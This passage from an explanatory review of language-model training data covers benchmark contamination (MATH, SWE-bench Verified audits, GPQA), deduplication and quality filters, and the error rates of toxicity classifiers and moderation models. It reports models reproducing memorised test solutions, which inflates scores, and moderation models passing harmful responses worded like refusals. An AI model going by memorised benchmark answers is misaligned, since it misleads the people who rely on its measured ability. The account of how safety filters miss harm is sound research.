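where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining and R is the number of copies. The second term shrinks as computation grows, so E is the loss that would remain however long the developers trained. Without contamination, E was about 3.6. Almost all the models that had trained on even one copy had a lower loss than this. If the formula holds far beyond the sizes tested, which is a large assumption, no amount of clean training could match the effect of a single copy on the loss.

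The effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the test problems or changed the numbers. Every contaminated model then scored close to zero, like the clean ones. A model of this size can solve almost no competition problems by itself, so it can do little with a leaked solution except repeat it. Spiesberger and colleagues did find gains on unseen items, but they tested very different models, and a capable model can learn a method from a leaked solution.

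Further training on new web text diluted the effect. As training went on, test loss fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, presumably because the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training split lowered the test loss for models with fewer than 10 copies in their pretraining data, made no difference at 10, and raised it above that. Schaeffer and colleagues think that fine-tuning teaches the models some mathematics but also makes them forget memorised solutions. A drop in a test score after fine-tuning is usually a bad sign, but in a contaminated model it may mean that the score now reflects the model's ability more accurately.

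Long answers are harder to repeat from memory because one wrong token can derail the rest. If ℓ_t is the model's loss on token t of a solution with T tokens, the probability of reproducing the whole solution is

$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right)$$

With a loss of 0.01 on every token, the model would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In heavily contaminated models, the loss falls over the course of a memorized solution, and if it falls fast enough, the model can reproduce even long solutions in full.

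The sampling temperature matters for the same reason. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks others more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by about half for models trained on 10 copies or fewer, and by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies. Benchmarks with one-word answers, such as multiple choice, don't have this protection.

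### SWE-bench Verified and other tests of closed models

When the training data is secret, researchers can still check whether a model reproduces test material it could hardly have guessed. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published such an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see.

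OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two separate faults in the benchmark, the first of which was in its tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. The best published score had by then reached 80.9%, close to the roughly 84% that a model would get by solving everything except the flawed problems.

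The second fault was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one problem, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, a rough estimate of how much outside knowledge may have helped, though the model could also have guessed some of the missing details.

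To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce what it had memorized. A second model rated how much specific information the tested model produced, and for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

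Some examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a problem's ID and reproduced details of the problem description and the official fix, including the line numbers, which is hard to explain without exposure to the problem. GPT-5.2 was given part of a description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.

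Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the official fix had deleted. Those lines were in the public project before the fix, and the code supplied with the problem includes them. Opus had evidently memorised part of the project, but these lines alone would not have helped it much on the benchmark.

The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It is weaker evidence about scores, because OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many points each model gained. Some of the knowledge is also useful in ordinary work. A programmer who knows Django's history is better at fixing Django, but we can infer little from that about how they would do on an unfamiliar project.

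OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same procedure had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from a second audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, mostly because of faulty tests and prompts, so a benchmark can measure ability poorly even when it has little contamination.

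The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* reports similar signs of contamination in Qwen2.5 models. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. It completed the remaining text correctly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

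A model that answers a question without having read all of it has almost certainly seen it before. But this evidence doesn't fully support the headline. The model might have solved many of these problems from the full text even if it had never seen them, so the test doesn't show how much of its normal score came from memory.

### Why matching scores do not rule out contamination

Reassuringly, independent testers usually get nearly the same scores as developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The published score for GPT-5 was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%, while for DeepSeek R1 the scores were 71.5% and 71.7%. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the eight was statistically significant.

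Not all the scores match. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of about 55% over 16 runs. The test is also not very sensitive, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer could overstate a score by 4 points or more without the difference being statistically significant.

Even perfect agreement between the two scores would not show whether contamination had raised them, because both runs use the same questions. Suppose a model would score 75% on new questions of the same difficulty, but scores 80% on GPQA Diamond because it has seen some of the questions. The developer and the independent tester will both report about 80%. An outsider who reran Soofi S on GPQA Diamond would likewise have confirmed the score its developers later withdrew.

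Independent runs can reveal other errors, such as a developer picking the best of several attempts or using faulty scoring software. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, because of a bug they helped fix. An outsider using the same program would have repeated the error.

Testing a model on questions written after its training ended seems a better check, but the result depends on how the questions are written. A lower score on the newer questions may mean that the older ones leaked. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on questions made from mathematics and physics papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs. On questions that asked models to fill in words removed from the papers' abstracts, most scores were lower for papers after the cutoff, by up to 6.6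 points. When a language model instead wrote multi-step problems from the same kind of papers, accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher after the cutoff.

Rewriting also removed the drop from LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, even though the solutions stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the absence of a drop does not prove that a model is uncontaminated. Developers' reports that a model does equally well on old and new questions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A drop does not prove contamination either, since newer questions may be harder.

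### Is training on the test task acceptable?

Some researchers think developers can't keep their training data separate from benchmarks and should stop comparing models as if they had. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider it wrong to train on test questions but acceptable, or at least unavoidable, to train on the test task. Training on the test task includes practicing on other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test, or choosing pretraining data because it improves benchmark scores.

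Their evidence comes from 56 untuned models. To compare models that had used different amounts of computation, they fitted benchmark accuracy A with

$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c_e is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

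The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests. This suggests that the advantage had come mostly from more practice at the type of task.

Memorised test questions probably don't explain newer models' advantage on MMLU. The advantage almost vanished when the researchers scored the same questions by the probability the model assigned to each answer, without listing the options as A, B, C and D. A model that had memorised the answers should have kept at least some of its lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which gave them a lead of 11 to 12 points.

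Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same practice before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where training at high altitude gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

This is a good way to decide which of two models is a better starting point for a specialised system, but it is less helpful for predicting how a model will do on a new kind of problem. If every model has been trained on murder mysteries, the ranking may be fair, but all the scores overstate how well the models would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Spiesberger and colleagues' reply, that developers should then say openly what their scores measure, applies here too.

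Fine-tuning every model on the same practice data also has practical limits. Outsiders can apply this remedy only to models they can fine-tune, which rules out many commercial ones. It also doesn't cancel the advantage from leaked test questions, because a model that has memorised the answers keeps them unless the extra training makes it forget. And developers would have to check the practice data for test questions, which brings back the problem of filtering.

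### Are safety benchmarks contaminated?

Safety benchmarks could have the same problem, because many consist of the same kind of harmful requests as safety-training sets. A model might learn to refuse the requests in a benchmark, or requests worded like them, and still comply with others. There is little measured evidence of how often this happens.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of how the last part of pretraining affects a model's later behaviour, gives the clearest figures. The researchers compared their safety-training data with three sets of harmful prompts. In BeaverTails, 196 of the 1,000 test prompts overlapped with the training data, 185 of them word for word. The overlap was much smaller in AdvBench (2 of 520 prompts) and among the unsafe prompts in XSTest (3 of 200). The researchers removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting results.

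The safety data still helped on the two benchmarks with little overlap, so the benefit there can't have come mainly from memorised prompts. On AdvBench, the measure of how far later training had eroded the model's refusals was 7.2 with the safety data and 11.8 with ordinary web text. But the figures don't show how much the overlap would have improved the BeaverTails result. A search for matching prompts would also miss most paraphrases.

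Other developers report no copied prompts, with the same limitation. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a safety monitor's training data with two tests of AI agents, ASB and AgentHarm, and found no shared runs of 10 or more words. *HARC* (2026) found that one of the training sets in its comparison overlapped with its attack benchmarks in topic but not in exact prompts. Developers would expect any useful safety data to overlap with the benchmarks in topic, but any semantic duplicates would be among the overlapping examples.

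The largest reported effect is in a study of guardrails, separate models that check requests and block harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 points. Young suggests the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts.

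The two sets of prompts differ in other ways that could produce such a gap. Many of the new prompts disguise a harmful request as business or research, which makes it harder to recognise. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public ones included at least 500 harmless ones. A guardrail that let everything through would get around 40% of the public prompts right and only 7% of the new ones, even if it had trained on neither set. To measure contamination, researchers would need new prompts with the same mix and difficulty as the old ones, or a guardrail whose training data they could search.

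## How are noisy and duplicate examples found?

Programs can check an answer against a known solution, detect broken formatting and find repeated text. Testing whether a response is good is harder, so developers use indirect scores, such as how predictable the text is to a model or how highly another model rates it. In researchers' comparisons, selecting examples by these scores often worked little or no better than picking the same number at random.

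### Four kinds of noise

Wrong answers are easiest to catch in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, had language models solve translated questions in Greek and kept a solution only if its final answer was right. Between 60% and 95% of solutions typically passed, depending on the source. This check misses faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer, and it cannot be used to check essays.

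A response that doesn't fit its instruction, such as "Buenos días" for a user who asked for French, may look fine by itself. A filter has to check the instruction and response together to catch the mistake.

Fixed rules can find much of the truncated or badly formatted text. In *ZGCM-1*, a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model, He, Liang and colleagues (2026) used rules to remove examples with missing turns, mislabelled speakers or stray pieces of the prompt template. In records of tool use, they also checked that every call had a matching result. They repaired a record only if it was clear which result belonged to which call, and otherwise deleted it.

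Repetition can occur within one response, when a model gets stuck in a loop, or across examples. Loops are hard to measure because they make a response longer, and every measure of looping that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried on their models' output tracked length. Across examples, a program can find exact copies by hashing each whole example, but finding near-copies requires a measure of overlap.

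### Jaccard similarity

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in both texts together. For two sets of n-grams A and B it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two requests are "Write a short poem about the sea in spring" and the same sentence ending in "winter". Each has nine words and therefore seven 3-grams. They share six of the eight distinct 3-grams between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would delete one of the requests, while a threshold of 0.8 would keep both. "Compose some verse on the ocean at springtime" shares no 3-gram with either, so its similarity to both is 0.

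Decontamination filters usually divide the number of shared n-grams by the number in the test item alone. If a question with 100 n-grams appears in full inside a conversation with 1,000, this gives a score of 1, while the Jaccard similarity is only 0.1. Jaccard similarity is therefore better suited to finding near-duplicate examples than to finding a test question inside a long example.

### MinHash

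The 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct SFT form about 2.3 trillion pairs, far too many to compare n-gram by n-gram. MinHash replaces each example's n-grams with a short list of numbers for estimating Jaccard similarity.

To get the first number, the program hashes every n-gram in the example and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this with other hash functions until it has, say, 128 numbers. For each hash function, the probability that two examples have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because the function in effect shuffles all the n-grams from both examples, and the smallest results match only if the n-gram that comes first is in both. Six of the eight distinct n-grams in the two poem requests appear in both, so the probability is 6/8.

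The share of matching numbers is therefore an estimate of J. With k numbers, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{k}}$$

or about 0.04 for the poem requests with 128 numbers.

Each comparison is now cheap, but there are still trillions of them. The program therefore splits each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two examples only if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of this is

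$$P = 1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$

With 16 bands of 8 numbers, the program would compare the poem requests 82% of the time. It would almost never miss a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and would skip 94% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

### Deduplication by embeddings

MinHash misses paraphrases because it compares n-grams. Developers find paraphrases by comparing embeddings, usually after sorting the examples into clusters with an algorithm such as k-means. K-means starts with k centre points and assigns each example to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

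The program compares examples only within each cluster. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, this reduces the 2.3 trillion comparisons to about 2.3 billion. The program links examples whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and keeps one from each linked group. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) used semantic deduplication to make a set of model-written safety requests more varied.

The method misses duplicates that fall in different clusters. It can also delete examples that aren't duplicates. If example A is close to B and B is close to C, the method may put all three in one group and keep only A, even though A and C contain different requests.

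Semantic similarity can show that two examples are near-duplicates, but not which one is correct. Suppose two examples ask for 17 × 6, and one gives 102 while the other gives 112. Their embeddings will be nearly identical, and a filter that keeps one at random has an even chance of keeping the wrong answer. Developers should therefore check answers before they remove duplicates.

Aggressive deduplication can also remove examples of rare skills. Different questions on a narrow subject can have very similar embeddings, as the results for algebra and security texts showed. A threshold that removes a few repeated requests for poems might remove most of a small collection of algebra problems. Counting the examples removed from each subject would show whether this has happened.

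### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Other filters score each example separately. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a response y of T tokens to a request x, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before token t. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Garbled text has a high perplexity, but so does a difficult proof or a text in a language the model barely knows. A fluent falsehood can have a low one.

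Researchers disagree about which examples to remove based on perplexity. Fang and colleagues dropped requests with very low perplexity, which suggests a trivial request, and those with very high perplexity, which suggests noise. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) instead tested keeping the examples with the highest perplexity, on the theory that a model learns most from difficult ones.

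Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much the instruction helps a model predict the response. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, define it as the ratio

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

where L(y | x) is the loss on the response when the model sees the instruction, and L(y) is the loss when it doesn't. If the instruction reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together. Below 1, the method prefers high ratios because the model presumably still has something to learn from those examples.

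This score can miss a mismatch. A request for "good morning" in French probably makes any greeting more likely, including a Spanish one, so an example with the Spanish greeting could have an unremarkable ratio. Uninformative tokens also affect the score. *T-SHIRT* (2025) reports that they made up over 20% of the response tokens in existing instruction sets, and that leaving them out changed the scores significantly.

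### Ratings by a language model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA models on the filtered set, the full set and about 9,000 random examples. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to four sets of instructions and preferred the models tuned on filtered data to both alternatives. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. The filtered version won 63 times and the full-data version 33 times, with 64 ties.

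The differences on standard benchmarks were small. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27.7 on four benchmarks with filtered data, 26.6 with random data and 27.9 with the full set. On HumanEval, the filtered model solved one more task than the random one. GPT-4 may also have favoured the filtered models because it scores the same kinds of answers highly as ChatGPT, which chose the data. The human evaluation reduces this concern, but it compared the filtered model only with the one tuned on the full set.

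The comparison with random examples matters because tuning on a smaller set can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the filter. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), models tuned on a random 5% of Alpaca outperformed models tuned on all of it. Models tuned on examples chosen by the AlpaGasus method did better still, so the method's ratings apparently helped too.

### Do filters beat random selection?

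Several recent studies compared filters with random subsets of the same size. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, tuned Llama 2 7B on them and tested it on seven benchmarks. Their random baseline drew equally from each source. Pandia and colleagues tuned OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ranked Greek solutions by the structure of their reasoning, giving most weight to signs that the writer had backtracked. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports tests on 10,000 examples from each of three instruction sets, with two models and five random seeds.

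The scores below are averages over each study's tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Filter | Examples kept | Filtered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model | ChatGPT ratings | 9,229 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Middle perplexity | 326,000 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| Ivison and colleagues | IFD | 326,000 | 35.7 | 47.5 |
| *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* | IFD | 10,000 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
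| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Reasoning structure | 15,607 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Pandia and colleagues | Highest perplexity | 2,500 | 46.2 | 48.8 |

The two results for IFD conflict. Most of the 12-point loss in Ivison and colleagues' experiment comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test on which the IFD model scored 17.0 and the random-selection model 87.9. Without SQuAD, the IFD model averages 38.9 and the random-selection model 40.8. On AlpacaEval, the IFD model scored higher, with 57.4 against 43.2. The filter seems to have favoured examples that teach chat-style answers over those that teach other skills. The models in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* had already been through instruction tuning, so a one-sided selection may have harmed them less.

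Pandia and colleagues also blame one-sidedness, having found that models did worse when tuned on subsets whose mix of examples was less like the full training set's. With 500 examples, the model tuned on the highest-perplexity ones scored 11.5 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 47.4 for random examples. They also tried clustering the embeddings and drawing one example from each cluster, much as a very strict deduplication filter would. With 12,500 examples, this beat random selection on MMLU (62.6 against 61.7) and HumanEval (40.2 against 37.5). With 2,500, it did worse than random selection on HumanEval (31.8 against 36.5).

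Small differences between filters' scores may be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their filter's half-point advantage is much smaller than this variation, so it isn't evidence that the filter helps. They estimate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs of each version. Three runs of one model give only a rough idea of the variation, and other models may be more stable. But Ivison and colleagues ran each filter only once, so their smaller gaps may also be due to chance, although a 12-point gap is probably too large to be.

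Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports that no method significantly outperformed five random draws of 10,000 examples from large, varied sets, but *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that filtering by DeepSeek-V3's ratings beat random filtering at most training-set sizes. In *FineVision* (2025), which covers training data for models that handle images and text, removing examples that a prompted model rated low generally did not help. Ratings may have worked on Alpaca partly because it had more poor examples to remove than a cleaner set would.

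Developers still use quality filters on large sets, and *ZGCM-1* gives one of the few detailed comparisons. Strict filtering cut a pool of about 2.08 million examples to 1.145 million, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 67.8 to 68.8. BBH rose by 10.1 points, but the average of the other five fell by about 0.8, and HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, fell from 73.8 to 67.6. The experiment didn't include a random subset of the same size, so it's unclear whether the quality scores made the difference. Still, the developers could discard 45% of the examples with little change in the average, which saves a lot of training time.

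Selection works better when developers know what they want the model to do. The best method in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, with an average score of 50.9, chose examples similar to samples of the test tasks. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods often beat random selection when choosing a few hundred examples, but that the advantage tended to shrink as the number approached 10,000. These methods select for relevance to a task, which is different from removing noise. They also come close to training on the test task, and the examples most similar to a benchmark's questions are the most likely to be semantic duplicates of them.

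### What quality scores leave out

Language-model judges tend to favour long, polished answers. A filter with the same preference would train the tuned model to write longer answers, and the judge would then score that model higher. Chen and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a prompt instructing GPT-4 not to let length influence it, though this may not remove the preference. Classifiers that select web pages for pretraining have a related problem. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that the quality they measure is close to similarity in style or subject.

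Ratings can also be too coarse to rank examples. According to *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), the scoring model from the DEITA selection method gave the single-turn examples in one test a score of 3, so its ratings hardly distinguished them.

A filter that rates each example separately does not consider how many similar ones remain. Filtering by ChatGPT's ratings removed 88% of Alpaca's coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole set. That left 85 of 718 coding examples, while removing them at the overall rate would have left about 127. Chen and colleagues think this is why their model showed no advantage in coding on one of their instruction sets. Setting a minimum number of examples for each subject would prevent such losses.

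Quality scores don't measure safety either. For their main filter, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT rate only accuracy, so clear, correct instructions for a burglary could score 5. They also tried rating helpfulness, but a refusal might score badly on that, so the filter could remove the examples that teach a model to refuse. *ZGCM-1* rated safety separately and filtered refusals as their own group, to remove unnecessary refusals but keep the ones that safety training needs. Even accurate, harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as Fang and colleagues found when they tuned models on ordinary mathematics problems.

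## How are toxic examples found, and what does removing them cost?

Developers look for toxic examples with tools that range from lists of banned words to language models that process a request and its response together. All of these tools miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. Deleting the flagged examples can also make a model worse at recognising and refusing harmful requests, because it learns to do this partly from examples that contain them.

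Suppose a user asks, "How can I film my flatmate having sex without her knowing?" and the response is, "I can't help with that. Filming someone in secret is a crime and could do her lasting harm." A good filter would keep this example, as it would the refused burglary request in the first section.

### Word lists

A word-list filter uses n-gram matching to find banned terms, most of which are single words. The flatmate example contains "sex", which is on the best-known list, so the filter deletes both the request and the refusal. If another user asks where to hide a camera in a bedroom and the response tells them, the filter keeps the example because it contains no banned word.

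That list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, later deleted every page that contained a word on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the deleted pages and found that only about 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

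Word lists also fail to distinguish quoting a word from using it. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects sentences that contain words from common lists, and one of them only reports that a man called a woman a "terrorist" when they met. Writers can get past a list by changing a few letters. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found misspelt swear words and words half hidden by asterisks in the filtered version of C4.

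Developers still use word lists to filter conversation data. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used a list of toxic strings to filter a set of real chatbot conversations that had already been filtered for toxicity. The list included Natsuki, Sayori, Monika and Yuri, four characters in a video game, because one prolific user kept writing about them. This is an easy way to remove a known source of toxic conversations, but it also deletes harmless requests that mention a real person named Monika.

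### Similarity to known toxic examples

A developer can instead embed a collection of known toxic examples and flag anything close to them. This could catch the hidden-camera request even if it is worded differently in the collection. But an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so the flatmate example would probably be close to toxic examples on the same subject, whether the response refuses or complies.

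For this reason, developers often train a classifier on top of the embeddings. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4 model rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and tuned a small embedding model on 10,000 of the ratings. They also had a 7-billion-parameter language model rate each page, and used the higher of the two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful pages but adds false alarms. If each tool wrongly flagged a different 5% of harmless pages, together they would flag 10%.

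### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer deletes every example that scores above a threshold such as 0.5. Unlike a word list, a classifier can learn that swearing is often friendly. It can also learn the labellers' mistakes. If most of the training texts that mention gay people are abusive, the word "gay" alone may raise the score.

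Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review the evidence for such errors. In one study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when they knew its likely dialect, which suggests that the labels are part of the problem. In another study, four detectors handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly but correctly passed only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing a reclaimed slur. Newer filters have similar problems. In *Data Caricatures*, 13 of the 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity were more likely to remove African American English than the English of white Americans.

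The flatmate example's score depends on which text the developer checks. The request alone would probably score high and the refusal low. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million chatbot conversations, marks a whole conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's moderation tool flags any message in it. About 5% of the conversations are marked. This rule could mark the flatmate example as unsafe whatever the assistant answered, and a developer who deleted all marked conversations would also lose the refusals in them.

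How much data a toxicity filter removes depends on where the examples come from. *WildChat* (2024) reports that OpenAI's tool flagged 5.93% of its collection of real conversations for sexual content, but no more than 0.02% of Alpaca or Dolly in any listed category. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the builders of a later version of WildChat removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the data, and kept 3.20 million.

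Scoring only the response would keep refusals in the data, but it would miss responses whose harm is clear only from the question, such as "Yes, that should work, and she won't notice."

### Moderation models

Moderation models are language models tuned to judge requests and responses, usually together. *WildGuard* (2024) describes one that labels separately whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. For the flatmate example, the right labels are yes, no and yes. With separate labels, a developer can delete only the examples with harmful responses and keep this one.

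The labels need to be interpreted carefully. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out that a response may neither refuse nor comply, and that WildGuard labels some responses harmful when they only repeat the request.

These models still miss many harmful responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 282 harmful responses, and the models caught between 64.9% and 75.5%. Feng and colleagues also examined WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". A model trained on such data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and may then pass a response that apologises and then gives harmful advice.

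### Errors in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues compared a word list, a toxicity classifier and three moderation models on test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech because they name a social group, quote hateful remarks to reject them, or contain friendly swearing. The hateful ones have no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of hateful sentences missed.

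| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0 / 100 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

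The word list never flags anything in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in a different script, so it has no false alarms. A developer who looked only at false alarms would think it worked best in Hindi. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares eleven multilingual moderation models, avoids this mistake by highlighting a low false-positive rate only if the model also catches at least half of the harmful cases.

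Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so the researchers also measured how well each system ranks the sentences:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{hateful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the language. In nine of the languages, the smallest moderation model averaged 0.65 and its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.81. The larger version improved the score only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and the score stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the sentences themselves don't explain the models' low scores.

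These sentences were designed to be hard, so error rates on ordinary instruction data should be lower. The moderation models were also used outside their usual task, since they are built to classify requests to a chatbot and were given no response. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools fall short. But they did not test the company's own product, and they published the results for every sentence.

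Filters don't always perform worse outside English. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety tool and found that it detected harm in Ukrainian at least as often as in English. Its false-positive rate was 4.3% on original Ukrainian text and 1.3% on English, but the difference was within the margin of error. All the Ukrainian false positives were sentences that differed only slightly from harmful ones. The tool had more trouble detecting subtle harm, such as showering someone with affection to manipulate them.

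As with contamination, even a low false-positive rate makes most flags wrong when harm is rare. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of the tool's flags would be correct for bullying, social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information) and recruiting people to launder money.

### What happens when models see less toxic text

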